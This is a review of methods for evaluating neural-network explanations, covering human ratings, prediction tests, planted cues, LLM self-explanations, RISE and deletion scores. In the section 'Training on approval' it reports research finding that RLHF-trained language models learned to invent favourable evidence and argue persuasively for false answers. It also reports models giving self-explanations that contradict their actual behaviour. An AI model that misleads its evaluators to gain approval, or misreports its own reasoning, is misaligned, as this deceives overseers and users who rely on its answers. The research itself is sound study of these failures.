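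This design comes closer than the salad study to isolating the effect of content, because the researchers assigned people to the charts at random and changed only the names. Automation bias could explain the similar ratings, but so could people's difficulty reading the charts. At most 5.6 per cent of participants could accurately describe what the scores on a given type of chart meant, and about half did not understand them at all. Someone who can't read a chart has little chance of noticing that it is scrambled, whether or not they trust computers. The survey also found no significant difference between the ratings, but with about 100 people per condition, it could easily have missed a difference of less than 0.4 standard deviations.

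Kaur and colleagues also found that people with more machine learning experience were more sceptical. They call the relationship strong, but the correlation between experience and rating the explanations as reasonable was only −0.17, so experience accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in those ratings.

### Preferences that change with the task

Even a careful rating may not predict how useful an explanation will be. Buçinca and colleagues tested this with 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that decided whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was right on 75 per cent of the photographs. It explained its decisions with either four photographs of meals it classed as similar or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

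In the first experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. This was a proxy task, a simpler substitute for the task people would use the system for. In the second, 102 people made the decision about fat themselves, and most of them saw the AI's recommendation and an explanation.

People who predicted the AI's decisions preferred explanations that showed similar meals to those that listed ingredients, by 62 per cent to 38. Among people who made the real decisions and saw explanations, 63 per cent preferred the ingredient lists, and the group also trusted those lists more. But when the AI was wrong, they gave the right answer 63 per cent of the time with similar meals and 48 per cent with ingredient lists. A designer who relied on either the trust ratings or the stated preferences from the real task would have chosen the explanation that made people worse at catching mistakes.

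The researchers suspect that people avoid mental effort. In the prediction task, participants had to study the ingredient lists to answer, and they found the lists harder work. In the real task, people could skip that work and accept the AI's recommendation, perhaps assuming that a system that gave such detailed reasons must be competent. This would be overreliance, which means following a system's advice without checking it.

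The experiments do not isolate this cause, because they differed in participants, pay and the information shown. The prediction task showed people the true fat content, while the real task showed them the AI's recommendation. The researchers also had 11 people think aloud as they made the real decisions, and eight of them preferred the similar meals, as in the prediction task. Thinking aloud may have forced them to put in the effort, but 11 people, most of them graduate students, are too few to settle the question. The reversal is more certain than its cause, since the researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

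Explanations did improve people's accuracy. They were right 46 per cent of the time without any AI, 68 per cent with recommendations alone, and 74 per cent when they also saw explanations. But they would have been right 75 per cent of the time if they had accepted every recommendation without looking at the food.

### Learning to give the reasons a person would give

The biases in people's judgements of explanations become harder to remove when researchers use those judgements, or people's own explanations, to train the system that explains. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) built such a system for *Frogger*, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river.

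Twelve people said aloud what they were doing as they played the game, then matched their remarks to particular moves, which gave 225 pairs of moves and reasons. From these pairs, the researchers wrote rules that produced similar sentences for any situation in the game, so that they would have correct reasons to check the system's output against. They used the sentences to train a network of the type that translates between languages. The network took a move and the state of the game before and after it, and produced a reason. MIT Technology Review gives the example "I'm moving left to stay behind the blue truck".

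Jacovi and Goldberg gave this kind of program as their example of plausibility without faithfulness. A program that plays *Frogger* may move left because that move has the highest score in a table built up over thousands of games, and the table may contain nothing about trucks. If another program made the same move in the same situation for a different reason, the explainer would produce the same sentence, because its input would be the same.

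Ehsan and colleagues define rationalization as explaining a program's behaviour as if a person had performed it, and they say openly that the result need not reflect the true process. Their tests accordingly counted a sentence as accurate if it fitted the rule for that situation. The network's accuracy was between 69 and 80 per cent on three versions of the game. Always using the most common rule would have scored about 20 per cent or less, so the network had learned quite well what a person would say.

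The researchers then had people compare three agents that played the same way. One gave the generated reasons, one only announced its moves, and one displayed numbers. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020), a later account of the project, gives the number of participants as 53. The participants found the reasons more satisfying than the announcements or the numbers. Neither of the other agents offered a reason in words, so the comparison can't show whether people liked these reasons because they were good or would have liked any reason.

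A second study, *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), dealt with that problem. The researchers collected more than 2,000 explained moves from 60 players and compared the generated reasons with the best human reason for each move and with a reason picked at random. People rated, among other things, whether a reason helped them understand why the agent behaved as it did. But human players made the moves in the videos, so there was no program's decision to understand, and the question still made sense to the people who answered it. A high rating on that question therefore cannot be evidence that an explanation is faithful to a network.

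### Training on approval

Companies train most chatbots partly on human approval. The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People first judge a model's outputs, then a second program learns to imitate their judgements, and finally the model trains to get high scores from that program. Nobody has to want the model to be misleading for this to go wrong. The share of answers that people approve is

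approval = P(correct) × P(approve | correct) + P(wrong) × P(approve | wrong)

If a model is right half the time, and people approve 80 per cent of its correct answers and 40 per cent of its wrong ones, its approval rate is 60 per cent. It can reach 70 per cent by being right 75 per cent of the time, or by getting people to approve 60 per cent of its wrong answers with no gain in accuracy. The reward is the same in both cases, so training will tend to produce whichever is easier to learn.

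Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured which of these happened to two small language models. The first answered two-choice questions about long passages and wrote an argument for each answer it chose. The researchers trained one version on people's ratings of such arguments and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the responses of two models. They then gave 35 experienced readers outputs from before and after training, and the readers did not know which were which.

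| Measure, before and after training | Ratings of arguments | General preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points |
| Readers' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% |
| Wrong answers that readers approved | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. The last row uses only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so its arguments had changed but its accuracy had not. After the model was trained on ratings of arguments, readers did worse than chance. Wen and colleagues concluded from the readers' comments that the model had learned to select or invent favourable evidence and to write consistent arguments for false conclusions.

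The second model wrote computer programs, and ten students checked them. Approval rose by 14.3 points, again with little gain in correctness. The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train on, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each program, rather than for human approval. The students used similar tests, and the reward agreed with their judgements almost as well as they agreed with one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). The result shows that rewarding a shallow check like the students' can raise approval without making programs much more correct.

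The time limits probably made the effect larger. Readers had three minutes per question, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around a quarter of an hour to read, so readers had to depend on the model's argument. With more time, they might have caught more of the false evidence, although ordinary chatbot users often spend less than three minutes on an answer.

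The experiment concerned arguments that an answer is right, and did not measure whether those arguments described how the model had reached it. The same reasoning applies even more strongly to a network's explanations of its own process, because people usually have no way to check them, whereas readers of a passage can in principle look up the true answer. If people reward the explanations that sound most like good reasoning, training on their ratings will not specifically favour faithful ones.

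### When ratings are the right measure

Some researchers would reply that this criticism judges ratings by a purpose they were never meant to serve. An explanation also has to communicate, and only the people who receive it can say whether they understood it. *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2019) treats persuasiveness to users as worth evaluating in its own right, but warns that different groups of users may disagree on complicated tasks.

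An explanation can be useful even if it doesn't describe how a program works. Mark Riedl, who worked on the *Frogger* system, gives the example of a match of the board game Go between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. The commentators talked about what AlphaGo was seeing and thinking. Riedl told MIT Technology Review that the program didn't work that way, but that he found the commentary essential to understanding what was happening. A viewer wants to know why a move is strong, and a good commentator can explain that without knowing anything about the program. Similarly, someone working beside a robot may need a quick sentence about what it is doing far more than an accurate account of its calculations.

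I think this reply is right about communication, but it needs two conditions. The first is that the user knows what kind of explanation they are getting. Nobody was likely to use the commentary to repair AlphaGo. But a bank that used similar commentary to show that its lending program ignored race would be misusing it, even if its customers found it clear.

The second is that usability involves more than whether people like an explanation. In the study of meals, people preferred the explanation that left them worse at catching the AI's errors. If an explanation is meant to help people make decisions, researchers have to measure those decisions. Ratings can then help them find out why an accurate explanation is failing. For example, Nourani's participants underestimated a classifier because its explanations made little sense to them, a problem that better presentation might solve.

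Herman's other proposal suggests a way to use ratings without relying on them to judge whether an explanation is faithful. Researchers would first produce the most faithful explanation they can and test it against the network, without human raters. They would then shorten or reword it for a particular audience, using ratings as a guide. Because this step can make the explanation less faithful, they would have to test the final version against the network again.

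## Testing whether an explanation helps people predict the network

Forward prediction, in which people predict the network's output, is a stricter test of an explanation than asking people to rate it. Researchers can check a prediction by running the network, whereas a rating has no wrong answer. The two tests can also give different results. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, had people do both and found no evidence that they predicted better when they had rated the explanation higher.

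A good score can still mislead, because people can often predict a network's output without learning anything from the explanation.

### Scoring well without the explanation's help

Sometimes an explanation reveals the network's output, as with the random highlights that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical saliency method whose maps encode only the network's output, for example by being red for "wolf" and blue for "husky". Real methods can do something similar. LIME, a popular one, runs the network on slightly altered copies of an input and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Its explanations usually include an estimate of the network's output, so anyone who sees the explanation for an item can read the prediction from it.

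People may also predict the true answer instead of the network's. Suppose a network labels photographs "cat" or "dog" and is right on 90 per cent of them. Somebody who ignores the explanations and correctly names every animal will predict the network's output 90 per cent of the time. If researchers reported only that score, the explanations would seem to work very well.

Most people make some mistakes of their own. Let a be the share of animals that a person names correctly, and q the share that the network gets right. If the person does equally well on the network's successes and its failures, then

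score = a × q + (1 − a) × (1 − q)

Suppose a person labels 95 per cent of the photographs correctly and predicts that a network with 90 per cent accuracy will choose the same labels. Their score is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 0.86. The first term covers photographs that both get right, and the second covers those that both get wrong, where they must agree because there are only two labels. If the researchers choose photographs so that the network is right on exactly half of them, the score is 0.5 however accurate the person is, so knowing about cats and dogs no longer helps them predict the network.

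Finally, people learn from examples. In one experiment by Colin and colleagues, people tried to predict how a network would sort leaves from two plant families. A group that saw only leaves and outputs, with no explanations, improved from 70.1 to 78.6 per cent over three short sessions. A group that also saw saliency maps during training scored 82.4 per cent in the last session. Without the first group for comparison, the maps might have received credit for everything above the 50 per cent chance level, when by then they added only about 4 points. (In the earlier sessions they added 12 or 13.)

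### Separating the effects

Hase and Bansal designed their experiment to deal with all three problems. They tested five explanation methods on two networks, one that judged whether a film review was positive and one that used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The forward test had four stages:

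1. People studied 16 examples with the true labels and the network's outputs, but no explanations.
2. They predicted the network's outputs for 16 or 32 new items.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the same new items again.

Participants never saw an explanation of an item whose output they had to predict, so the explanations couldn't reveal the answer. They knew that the network was right on half of the items. They also had to make a prediction for every item, because some methods produce rules that apply to very few cases, and these methods look better than they should if people can skip the rest.

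In a second test, people saw an item, the network's output for it, and an edited version of the item. They predicted the output for the edited version, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. Half of the edits changed the output, so always answering "no change" would score 50 per cent. The 2018 failure-prediction test also balanced right and wrong answers, but it had no round without explanations.

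Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons across 2,166 predictions and found two clear improvements. LIME raised accuracy on the census data by 11.3 points (95 per cent interval about 2 to 20), and a method that compares each item with similar stored cases raised accuracy on edited items by 9.5 points (about 1 to 18). But with 20 comparisons, about one would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance even if no method worked, so the evidence that any method helped is weak. The intervals are also wide enough that the study could have missed real benefits from the other methods.

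People gave some of their highest ratings to an explanation that combined several methods, but it did not clearly improve their predictions. For the film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in prediction accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points, so ratings and usefulness could still be modestly linked.

One of the edited reviews suggests why people failed. The network classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The researchers replaced "bittersweet", "rich" and "human" with "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid", and the network's output became negative. LIME had listed all three original words but given them very small weights, so a careful reader would have expected the edit to make no difference. Only 7 of 13 predictions were right. Here a person could predict wrongly because they understood the explanation perfectly,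 and a rating would probably not have revealed the problem.

Colin and colleagues object that Hase and Bansal's participants always predicted without explanations first and then predicted the same items again, so practice could explain some of the improvement. A group that did both rounds without explanations would have measured the effect of practice. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, raise the same concern about order and another about hiding explanations during the test. They think hiding them makes the network too hard to learn from a few examples, so people fall back on what they already believe.

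### Networks that break people's expectations

Belief bias is the tendency to judge a claim or prediction by whether it agrees with what one already believes. Psychologists study it with valid arguments whose conclusions are hard to believe. One such argument is that birds are animals and animals can't fly, so birds can't fly. People reject this argument as invalid more often than the same argument about cats, because they know that birds fly.

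Belief bias makes a network easy to predict if it behaves as people expect, so González and colleagues also tested one that didn't. Both of their networks received a question and a passage and had to mark the words that answered the question. The good network had learned to answer properly. The researchers had trained the other, the last-word network, to mark the first place in the passage where the last word of the question appeared. If the question asked when the Latin version of the word "Norman" was first recorded, a person would look for a date, but the last-word network would mark the first "recorded" in the passage.

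The experiment compared two methods that score each word. Plain gradients measure how quickly the network's output changes when the numbers representing a word change slightly. Integrated gradients add up these measurements along a path from a neutral input to the real one. People saw passages with either the ten highest-scoring words highlighted or no highlights, and marked the words they thought the network would choose. They then saw its actual choice. Some passages contained a distracting sentence of a kind that fools networks but not people.

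| Network and passages | No explanation | Integrated gradients | Plain gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good network, ordinary passages | 45% | 84% | 79% |
| Good network, distracting sentence | 38% | 52% | 49% |
| Last-word network, ordinary passages | 16% | 58% | 69% |
| Last-word network, distracting sentence | 12% | 63% | 72% |

The figures give the share of predictions that matched the network's answer, excluding each person's first 15 questions as practice. In the usual kind of experiment, with a good network and ordinary passages, integrated gradients scored 5 points higher than plain gradients. Each figure comes from about 200 predictions, so that difference has a standard error of about 4 points and the lead is uncertain. With the last-word network, plain gradients did better by 11 points on ordinary passages, a difference that González and colleagues report as statistically significant.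 A cautious researcher who ran only the usual experiment would have called it a tie and missed the advantage of plain gradients on the last-word network.

Without highlights, people often kept predicting the true answer instead of the last-word network's answer, even though they saw the network's answer after every question. On ordinary passages, they predicted the true answer 48 per cent of the time and the network's answer 16 per cent of the time.

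Better understanding of the network may not explain all of the improvement with highlights. On the good network, people found the *true* answer 46 per cent of the time without highlights and 88 per cent with integrated gradients, which suggests that the highlights showed them where to look. González and colleagues argue that limiting the display to ten words controls how much it reveals, but choosing among ten words is far easier than choosing among all those in a passage. If one method tends to highlight words closer to the network's answer, it will do better in this test even if people learn nothing more about the network from it.

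Researchers disagree about whether people should see the explanation while they predict. People may copy the answer from an explanation they can see, but without it they may be unable to remember or apply what they learned. Hase and Bansal's edited items are a reasonable compromise, because people can see the explanation of the original item but have to work out what it implies for the edited version.

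González and colleagues also had 48 people compare highlights from two networks and choose the better one. When the last-word network was one of the two, people chose correctly 89 per cent of the time with plain gradients and 95 per cent with integrated gradients. When the researchers replaced it with a network that was merely mediocre, the figures were 85 and 52 per cent. In half of their comments on integrated gradients in that comparison, people complained that the highlighted words were irrelevant. The researchers leave open the possibility that integrated gradients were the more faithful method and that the network did use those words. Researchers can use a prediction test to find which method works best for a group of people, but not to determine whether the network used the highlighted words.

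### Uninformative maps and similar examples

Colin and colleagues included a control map to check whether people did better just because they had something to look at. It showed what stands out to the eye in a photograph and looked like a saliency map. But it was calculated without using the network, so, like the meal app's empty explanations, it carried no information about the network's decision.

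The researchers collected data from 1,150 people, of whom 723 passed the screening for the main analysis. Each person belonged to one group, which saw no explanations, the uninformative maps, or maps from one of six real methods. People studied five images with the network's outputs, predicted the outputs for seven new images without any explanations, and did this three times. They could look back at the training images during the test, so they didn't have to rely on memory. The researchers then compared each group with the one that had seen no explanations:

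usefulness = accuracy after training with explanations / accuracy after training without them

A score of 1 means that the explanations made no difference. There were three tasks.

| Task | Uninformative map | Best real method | Methods clearly better than no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 0.95 | 1.34 | 3 of 6 |
| Two families of leaves | 1.02 | 1.13 | 3 of 6 |
| Kit foxes and red foxes | 0.94 | 1.00 | none |

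The husky network had learned to use the background, such as snow or grass, and saliency maps helped people notice this. With the best method, GradCAM, people's average accuracy rose from about 62 to 82 per cent. The uninformative maps did not help, so the benefit must have come from what the real maps marked. The uninformative maps scored close to 1, the score for having no explanation, and slightly above it on the leaves, so Colin and colleagues go too far in concluding that a wrong explanation is worse than none.

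The researchers then checked whether a standard faithfulness score could have predicted which methods would help. A program calculates this score by removing the parts of an image that a map marks as important. The scores did not predict usefulness, and the methods that helped least on the huskies and leaves were among those with the best scores. This might be because the score is a poor measure of faithfulness, or because people can't use the more faithful maps. The experiment doesn't show which, but either way, a researcher who chose a method by its score could end up with one that doesn't help people.

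None of the methods helped with the foxes, perhaps because saliency maps show where a network finds its evidence but not what it finds there. If a map marks the ears of both kit foxes and red foxes, the reader still doesn't know whether the network tells the foxes apart by the size, shape or colour of their ears. Colin and colleagues found that maps were less useful when the areas they marked looked alike in the two classes. This fits their explanation, but they tested only three tasks, so some other difference between the tasks could be responsible.

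A saliency map should also help people more than simply showing them similar examples. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people whether a network's label for a photograph was right. Everyone saw the label and the network's confidence in it. Some also saw a saliency map, and others saw the three training pictures with that label most similar to the photograph according to the network's internal measurements.

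On photographs of many kinds of object, people were right 76.1 per cent of the time with the three pictures, 72.6 per cent with GradCAM and 72.4 per cent with the confidence alone. With a map that marked the most prominent object without using the network, they scored 72.1 per cent, about the same as with GradCAM. On breeds of dog, people did worse with the three pictures (57.2 per cent) than with the confidence alone (61.7 per cent).

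How these scores compare with guessing depends on the mix of photographs. Two thirds of the photographs that Nguyen and colleagues chose had a wrong label, so a person who always answered "wrong" would have scored about 67 per cent, which is higher than any group's score on the dogs.

The comparison also measures how well people can check the network's label, which is slightly different from how well they understand the network. Someone who doesn't know what a lorikeet looks like can learn from three pictures and then check the label herself. This is useful if her job is to catch errors, but she may know no more than before about how the network reached its label.

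### Planted cues

People can predict a network's outputs correctly and still be wrong about the reasons for them. To check whether people have the reasons right, researchers need to know what the network uses. They can plant a cue in the training examples, as other researchers did with telltale words, and then ask people to find it.

*Two4Two* (Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt, 2021) describes a program that draws pictures for this purpose. The pictures show two imaginary animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each built from eight blocks. Peeky has one pair of legs moved inwards, and Stretchy has the same pair moved outwards. The program can also vary the animals' colour, block shape and posture, as well as the background. Nobody has prior beliefs about how to recognise a Peeky, which greatly reduces the scope for belief bias.

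*Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022), a later study with this program, made the legs ambiguous in some pictures by using positions that were equally likely for either animal. In those pictures, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue, so a network could improve its score by learning about colour. In the rest of the pictures, colour gradually became uninformative, which made the cue harder for people to spot.

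The researchers then changed one feature at a time and ran the network again. Changing the legs flipped its output in 41.7 per cent of cases, and changing the colour flipped it in 7.1 per cent. These results showed that the network did use colour, and they gave the researchers an answer key that did not depend on anyone's opinion.

The key was imperfect. Changing the shape of the blocks flipped 3.9 per cent of outputs, and bending the animal flipped 3.6 per cent. The researchers still counted shape as relevant and posture as irrelevant, because changes in shape tended to push the output in a consistent direction, while changes in posture pushed it either way. This is sensible, but a participant who took "relevant" to mean "able to change the output" had some grounds for disagreeing.

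In the main study, 240 people each saw one of three displays and then said whether each of five features was relevant to the network. The researchers excluded people who had copied their answers or seriously misunderstood the task, which left 192.

- One group saw a grid of 50 ordinary pictures, sorted by how strongly the network leaned towards Peeky or Stretchy. They got 80.8 per cent of the answers right.
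- Another saw rows in which an animal gradually changed until the network's output changed. They got 84.5 per cent right, which is not significantly different.
- The remaining group saw pictures with highlighted regions that stood for patterns inside the network, known as concepts. They got about 32 per cent right, where random answers would have scored 50.

The gradually changing pictures helped people find the colour cue, which 82 per cent of that group identified, compared with 59 per cent of those who saw the grid. But the background also changed very slightly in these pictures, and some people concluded that it mattered. In the group that saw concepts, about four in five people wrongly called the background relevant. Many of them had expected the display to highlight the whole of a relevant feature every time, but it often highlighted the whole animal.

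In their written reasons, some people said colour was irrelevant because they had seen both blue Peekies and blue Stretchies. They were looking for a rule without exceptions, but the network had learned a tendency. They mostly missed the colour cue, whichever display they saw.

The sorted grid is a demanding baseline because it contains only pictures and outputs, with no explanation. A similar grid still left room for improvement in the 2021 study, where only 43 per cent of 30 people found a planted colour cue and 47 per cent found a cue based on how the animal was turned.

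Planting a cue gives researchers a known correct answer, which they lack for ordinary photographs, but it makes the setting artificial. Sixt and colleagues argue that a method which fails on these animals would probably also fail on real photographs whose important features overlap in the same part of the image. This seems fair, but success on the animals would be harder to interpret. People would have strong ideas about what "woman" ought to depend on in the kitchen photographs, and the animals were designed to avoid such ideas. The researchers also asked about each of the five features by name. An engineer looking for an unknown fault has no such list and might never think to ask about colour.

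### Predicting language models from their own explanations

A chatbot can write an explanation of any answer on request, so researchers have begun to test whether these explanations help anyone predict its other answers. Most tests follow Hase and Bansal's second design. A predictor sees a question, the chatbot's answer and a changed version of the question, and predicts the chatbot's answer to the changed version with and without the explanation.

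Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did this for 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, mostly drawn from tables of real data. A model might decide whether a patient has heart disease, for example, and the predictor then has to say what it would decide for a patient who differs in one or two details. The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieved:

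gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70 per cent of the time without explanations and 79 per cent with them, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30 per cent. The 18 models had gains of 11 to 37 per cent, which correspond to 4 to 11 more correct predictions per hundred.

As a control, Mayne and colleagues had other models explain the same answers. Those explanations helped less than the model's own, even when the other models were stronger. Another model can generate a plausible reason for an answer but has no access to the process that produced it. The extra benefit of a model's own explanation therefore suggests that it contains some information about that model's decisions, beyond a plausible argument.

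Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning they led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. Anyone who believed this explanation would have predicted that it would still go straight on if the men and women were swapped, but when the researchers swapped them, it chose to swerve.

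All the predictors in that study were language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also tested 28 people, who predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, or roughly 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which is too few to rule out chance. The clearest effect was on their average confidence, which rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The abstract, however, describes a consistent improvement for both people and models.

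Some explanations even led participants to change correct predictions to wrong ones. Hong and Roth call these explanations persuasive but not diagnostic. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this as a sign that the model would call police work dangerous.

Hong and Roth's language-model predictors improved much more, by about 15 or 30 points on average, depending on the model. This may be partly because the models could apparently decline to guess, so an explanation could raise their score just by making them more likely to answer. They also agreed with people's predictions only about 60 per cent of the time, on questions with two possible answers. It is therefore risky to assume that explanations would help people as much as they helped Mayne and colleagues' predictors.

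Even for language models, the benefit depends on the task. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations of mistakes and unusual behaviour in response to open-ended prompts. The models' ordinary explanations did not help any of five predictors. After the researchers trained the models to explain themselves, the new explanations helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones worse, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Such claims harm a weak predictor less, since more of its own guesses would have been wrong anyway.

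Open-ended answers also need to be scored differently. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that says its news summaries should include the key event. A reader can then predict that a summary of an article about the opening of the Paris Olympics will mention the ceremony, but can't predict its wording. Researchers therefore have to score whether the explanation narrowed down the possible answers, which requires some of the judgement that prediction tests were meant to remove.

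### A checklist of controls

No study used all of these controls, and some are hard to combine. Each one catches a different way a prediction test can make an explanation look better than it is.

| Control | Failure it exposes |
|---|---|
| Have a separate group predict the same items without explanations | People learn from the examples, but the explanation gets the credit |
| Choose items so that the network is right on half of them | People predict the true answer instead of the network's |
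| Include a network that behaves unlike a person | Belief bias makes a method look good because the network does what people expect |
| Hide the explanation during the test, or ask about an altered item | People read the output off the explanation |
| Put each person in only one group | Practice looks like an effect of the explanation |
| Give one group an uninformative explanation | People do better because they have something to look at |
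| Compare with similar examples or a sorted grid of outputs | A simpler aid would have helped just as much |
| Have an outside model explain the same answer | Any plausible argument would have helped just as much |
| Make people predict every item | A method looks accurate because people skip the cases it doesn't cover |
| Record confidence as well as accuracy | People become surer without becoming more accurate |
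| Plant a cue and confirm that the network uses it | People predict the output correctly but give the wrong reason for it |

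## Replacing the human judge with a test on the network

Prediction tests still need people, but Saenko's second experiment of 2018 used none. Petsiuk and colleagues developed RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation), a method of making saliency maps, and two scores for grading any saliency map. Both the maps and the scores come from hiding parts of a photograph and running the network again.

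In TechTalks' *Explainable AI*, Saenko traces the work to a problem with captions. Her group had trained networks on short YouTube videos, and when a video showed a kitchen, the caption often began with "A woman is". When a caption was wrong, the researchers couldn't tell whether the network had misjudged the person or had ignored the person and used the pots and pans. They wanted a method that needed only a network's inputs and outputs, so it would work on any design.

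### How RISE makes a saliency map

RISE hides random parts of a photograph thousands of times and records the network's score for a label, such as "woman", each time. The importance of a pixel is the average score over the masks that leave it visible:

S(λ) = E[ f(I ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1 ]

Here I is the image and λ is the pixel. M is a random mask with a 1 for each visible pixel and a 0 for each hidden one, and ⊙ means multiplying the image by the mask, pixel by pixel. The network f gives the score, and E is the average over masks.

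Suppose the kitchen photograph has only three regions, the kitchen fittings, the woman and a window, and the network's score for "woman" is

score = 0.1 + 0.7 if the kitchen is visible + 0.1 if the woman is visible

The window adds nothing. With three regions there are eight possible masks, and each region is visible in four of them.

| Region | Scores when it is visible | Importance |
|---|---|---|
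| Kitchen | 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.85 |
| Woman | 0.2, 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Window | 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.50 |

The window gets an importance of 0.50 even though the network ignores it, because 0.50 is the average score over all eight masks. An importance is therefore meaningful only when compared with those of other parts of the same photograph. Here the parts are ranked correctly, and the kitchen has by far the highest importance.

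A real photograph has too many pixels for anyone to try every mask, so Petsiuk and colleagues used a random sample of coarse ones:

1. Make a grid of 7 by 7 cells and give each cell an equal chance of being visible or hidden.
2. Enlarge the grid to slightly more than the size of the photograph, blending smoothly between neighbouring cells. Many pixels then end up dimmed instead of completely hidden.
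3. Cut a piece the size of the photograph from a random position, so that the cells do not always fall in the same places.
4. Multiply the photograph by the mask, run the network and record the score.
5. Repeat with new masks, and average the masks using the scores as weights.

With N masks, the last step gives

S(λ) ≈ (1 / (N × E[M])) × Σ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) × Mᵢ(λ)

where E[M] is the average value of a mask, about 0.5 here. The researchers used 4,000 masks per photograph for one network, VGG16, and 8,000 for another, ResNet50. They avoided hiding pixels one by one because small scattered changes can shift a network's score erratically, and because a useful average would then need far more masks. Even so, some of their maps were noisy, especially when objects in the photograph differed in size.

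The same procedure works for captions if f is the probability of the next word. For the caption "A horse and carriage on a city street", the researchers made separate maps for "horse", "carriage" and "white", which was not in the caption. TechTalks ends by suggesting that Saenko could now see why her program mislabelled people in kitchens, but the paper's captioning example is the horse and carriage.

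### The deletion and insertion scores

The deletion score tests whether the pixels that a map ranks highest are the ones the network needs. A program calculates it as follows:

1. Run the network on the whole photograph and record the score for the label.
2. Set the most important pixels, according to the map, to zero.
3. Run the network again and record the new score.
4. Repeat with the next most important pixels until none are left.
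5. Plot the scores against the share of pixels removed, and find the area under the curve.

A low area is good, because it means that the score fell early. In the invented example, a map that ranks the kitchen first, then the woman, then the window produces scores of 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of

(0.55 + 0.15 + 0.10) / 3 = 0.267

A human judge would probably prefer a map that ranks the woman first and the kitchen second. Deleting them in that order produces scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and an area of 0.467. This is the worse result of the two maps, as it should be, because the network relies more on the kitchen than on the woman.

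The insertion score works in the opposite direction. The program starts with a heavily blurred copy of the photograph, restores the most important pixels first, and measures how quickly the network's score rises, so a larger area under the curve is better. If we treat a blurred region as hidden, restoring the kitchen first gives 0.733 and restoring the woman first gives 0.533.

Boston University's article describes a simpler test. A second program obscures the highlighted parts of the photograph, and the explanation is good if the network can no longer make the same decision. A map that highlighted the entire photograph would pass that test. The area scores avoid this problem because they depend on the order in which pixels disappear.

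### The case for leaving people out

Petsiuk and colleagues argue that leaving people out makes an evaluation fairer and truer to how the classifier treats a picture, and also quicker and cheaper. They were discussing people's markings of objects, but the argument applies equally to people's ratings.

They still reported one measure based on human markings, the pointing game. A map scores a hit if its single most important point falls inside the box that a person drew around the object, and a miss otherwise:

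pointing accuracy = hits / (hits + misses)

The kitchen network's map would miss, because its highest point would be on the cooker, outside the box around the woman.

On the two automatic scores, RISE did better with ResNet50 than LIME, GradCAM (which uses numbers from inside the network) and a sliding-window method that covers one square at a time.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
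|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| GradCAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 |

RISE's scores varied by less than 0.001 between runs with different random masks, so its lead was not due to a lucky choice of masks. However, LIME used only 1,000 altered copies of each photograph, while RISE used 8,000 masks, so some of RISE's advantage over LIME may come from more computation. With VGG16, RISE's lead over LIME on deletion was only 0.003, about the same as the variation between runs with that network.

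In the pointing game, RISE was clearly best on one collection of photographs with VGG16, scoring 87.3 per cent against 80.0 for the next method. With ResNet50 it scored 88.9 per cent and came third, behind a method with 90.6. Petsiuk and colleagues caution that a method that points well may not be identifying what caused the network's output. If so, RISE's rank in either test is weak evidence of how well it explains the network's decisions.

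### Pictures the network has never seen

The deletion test gives a network photographs with large blank areas, but the network was trained on whole photographs. Its score may fall because the deletion removed evidence it was using, or only because the image is unlike those it was trained on.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the second effect can be. Their ResNet-50 labelled 76.7 per cent of ordinary test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. They then trained new networks on photographs altered in the same way, and these got 63.5 per cent right. The remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of the information needed for the right label, but the original network could not use it.

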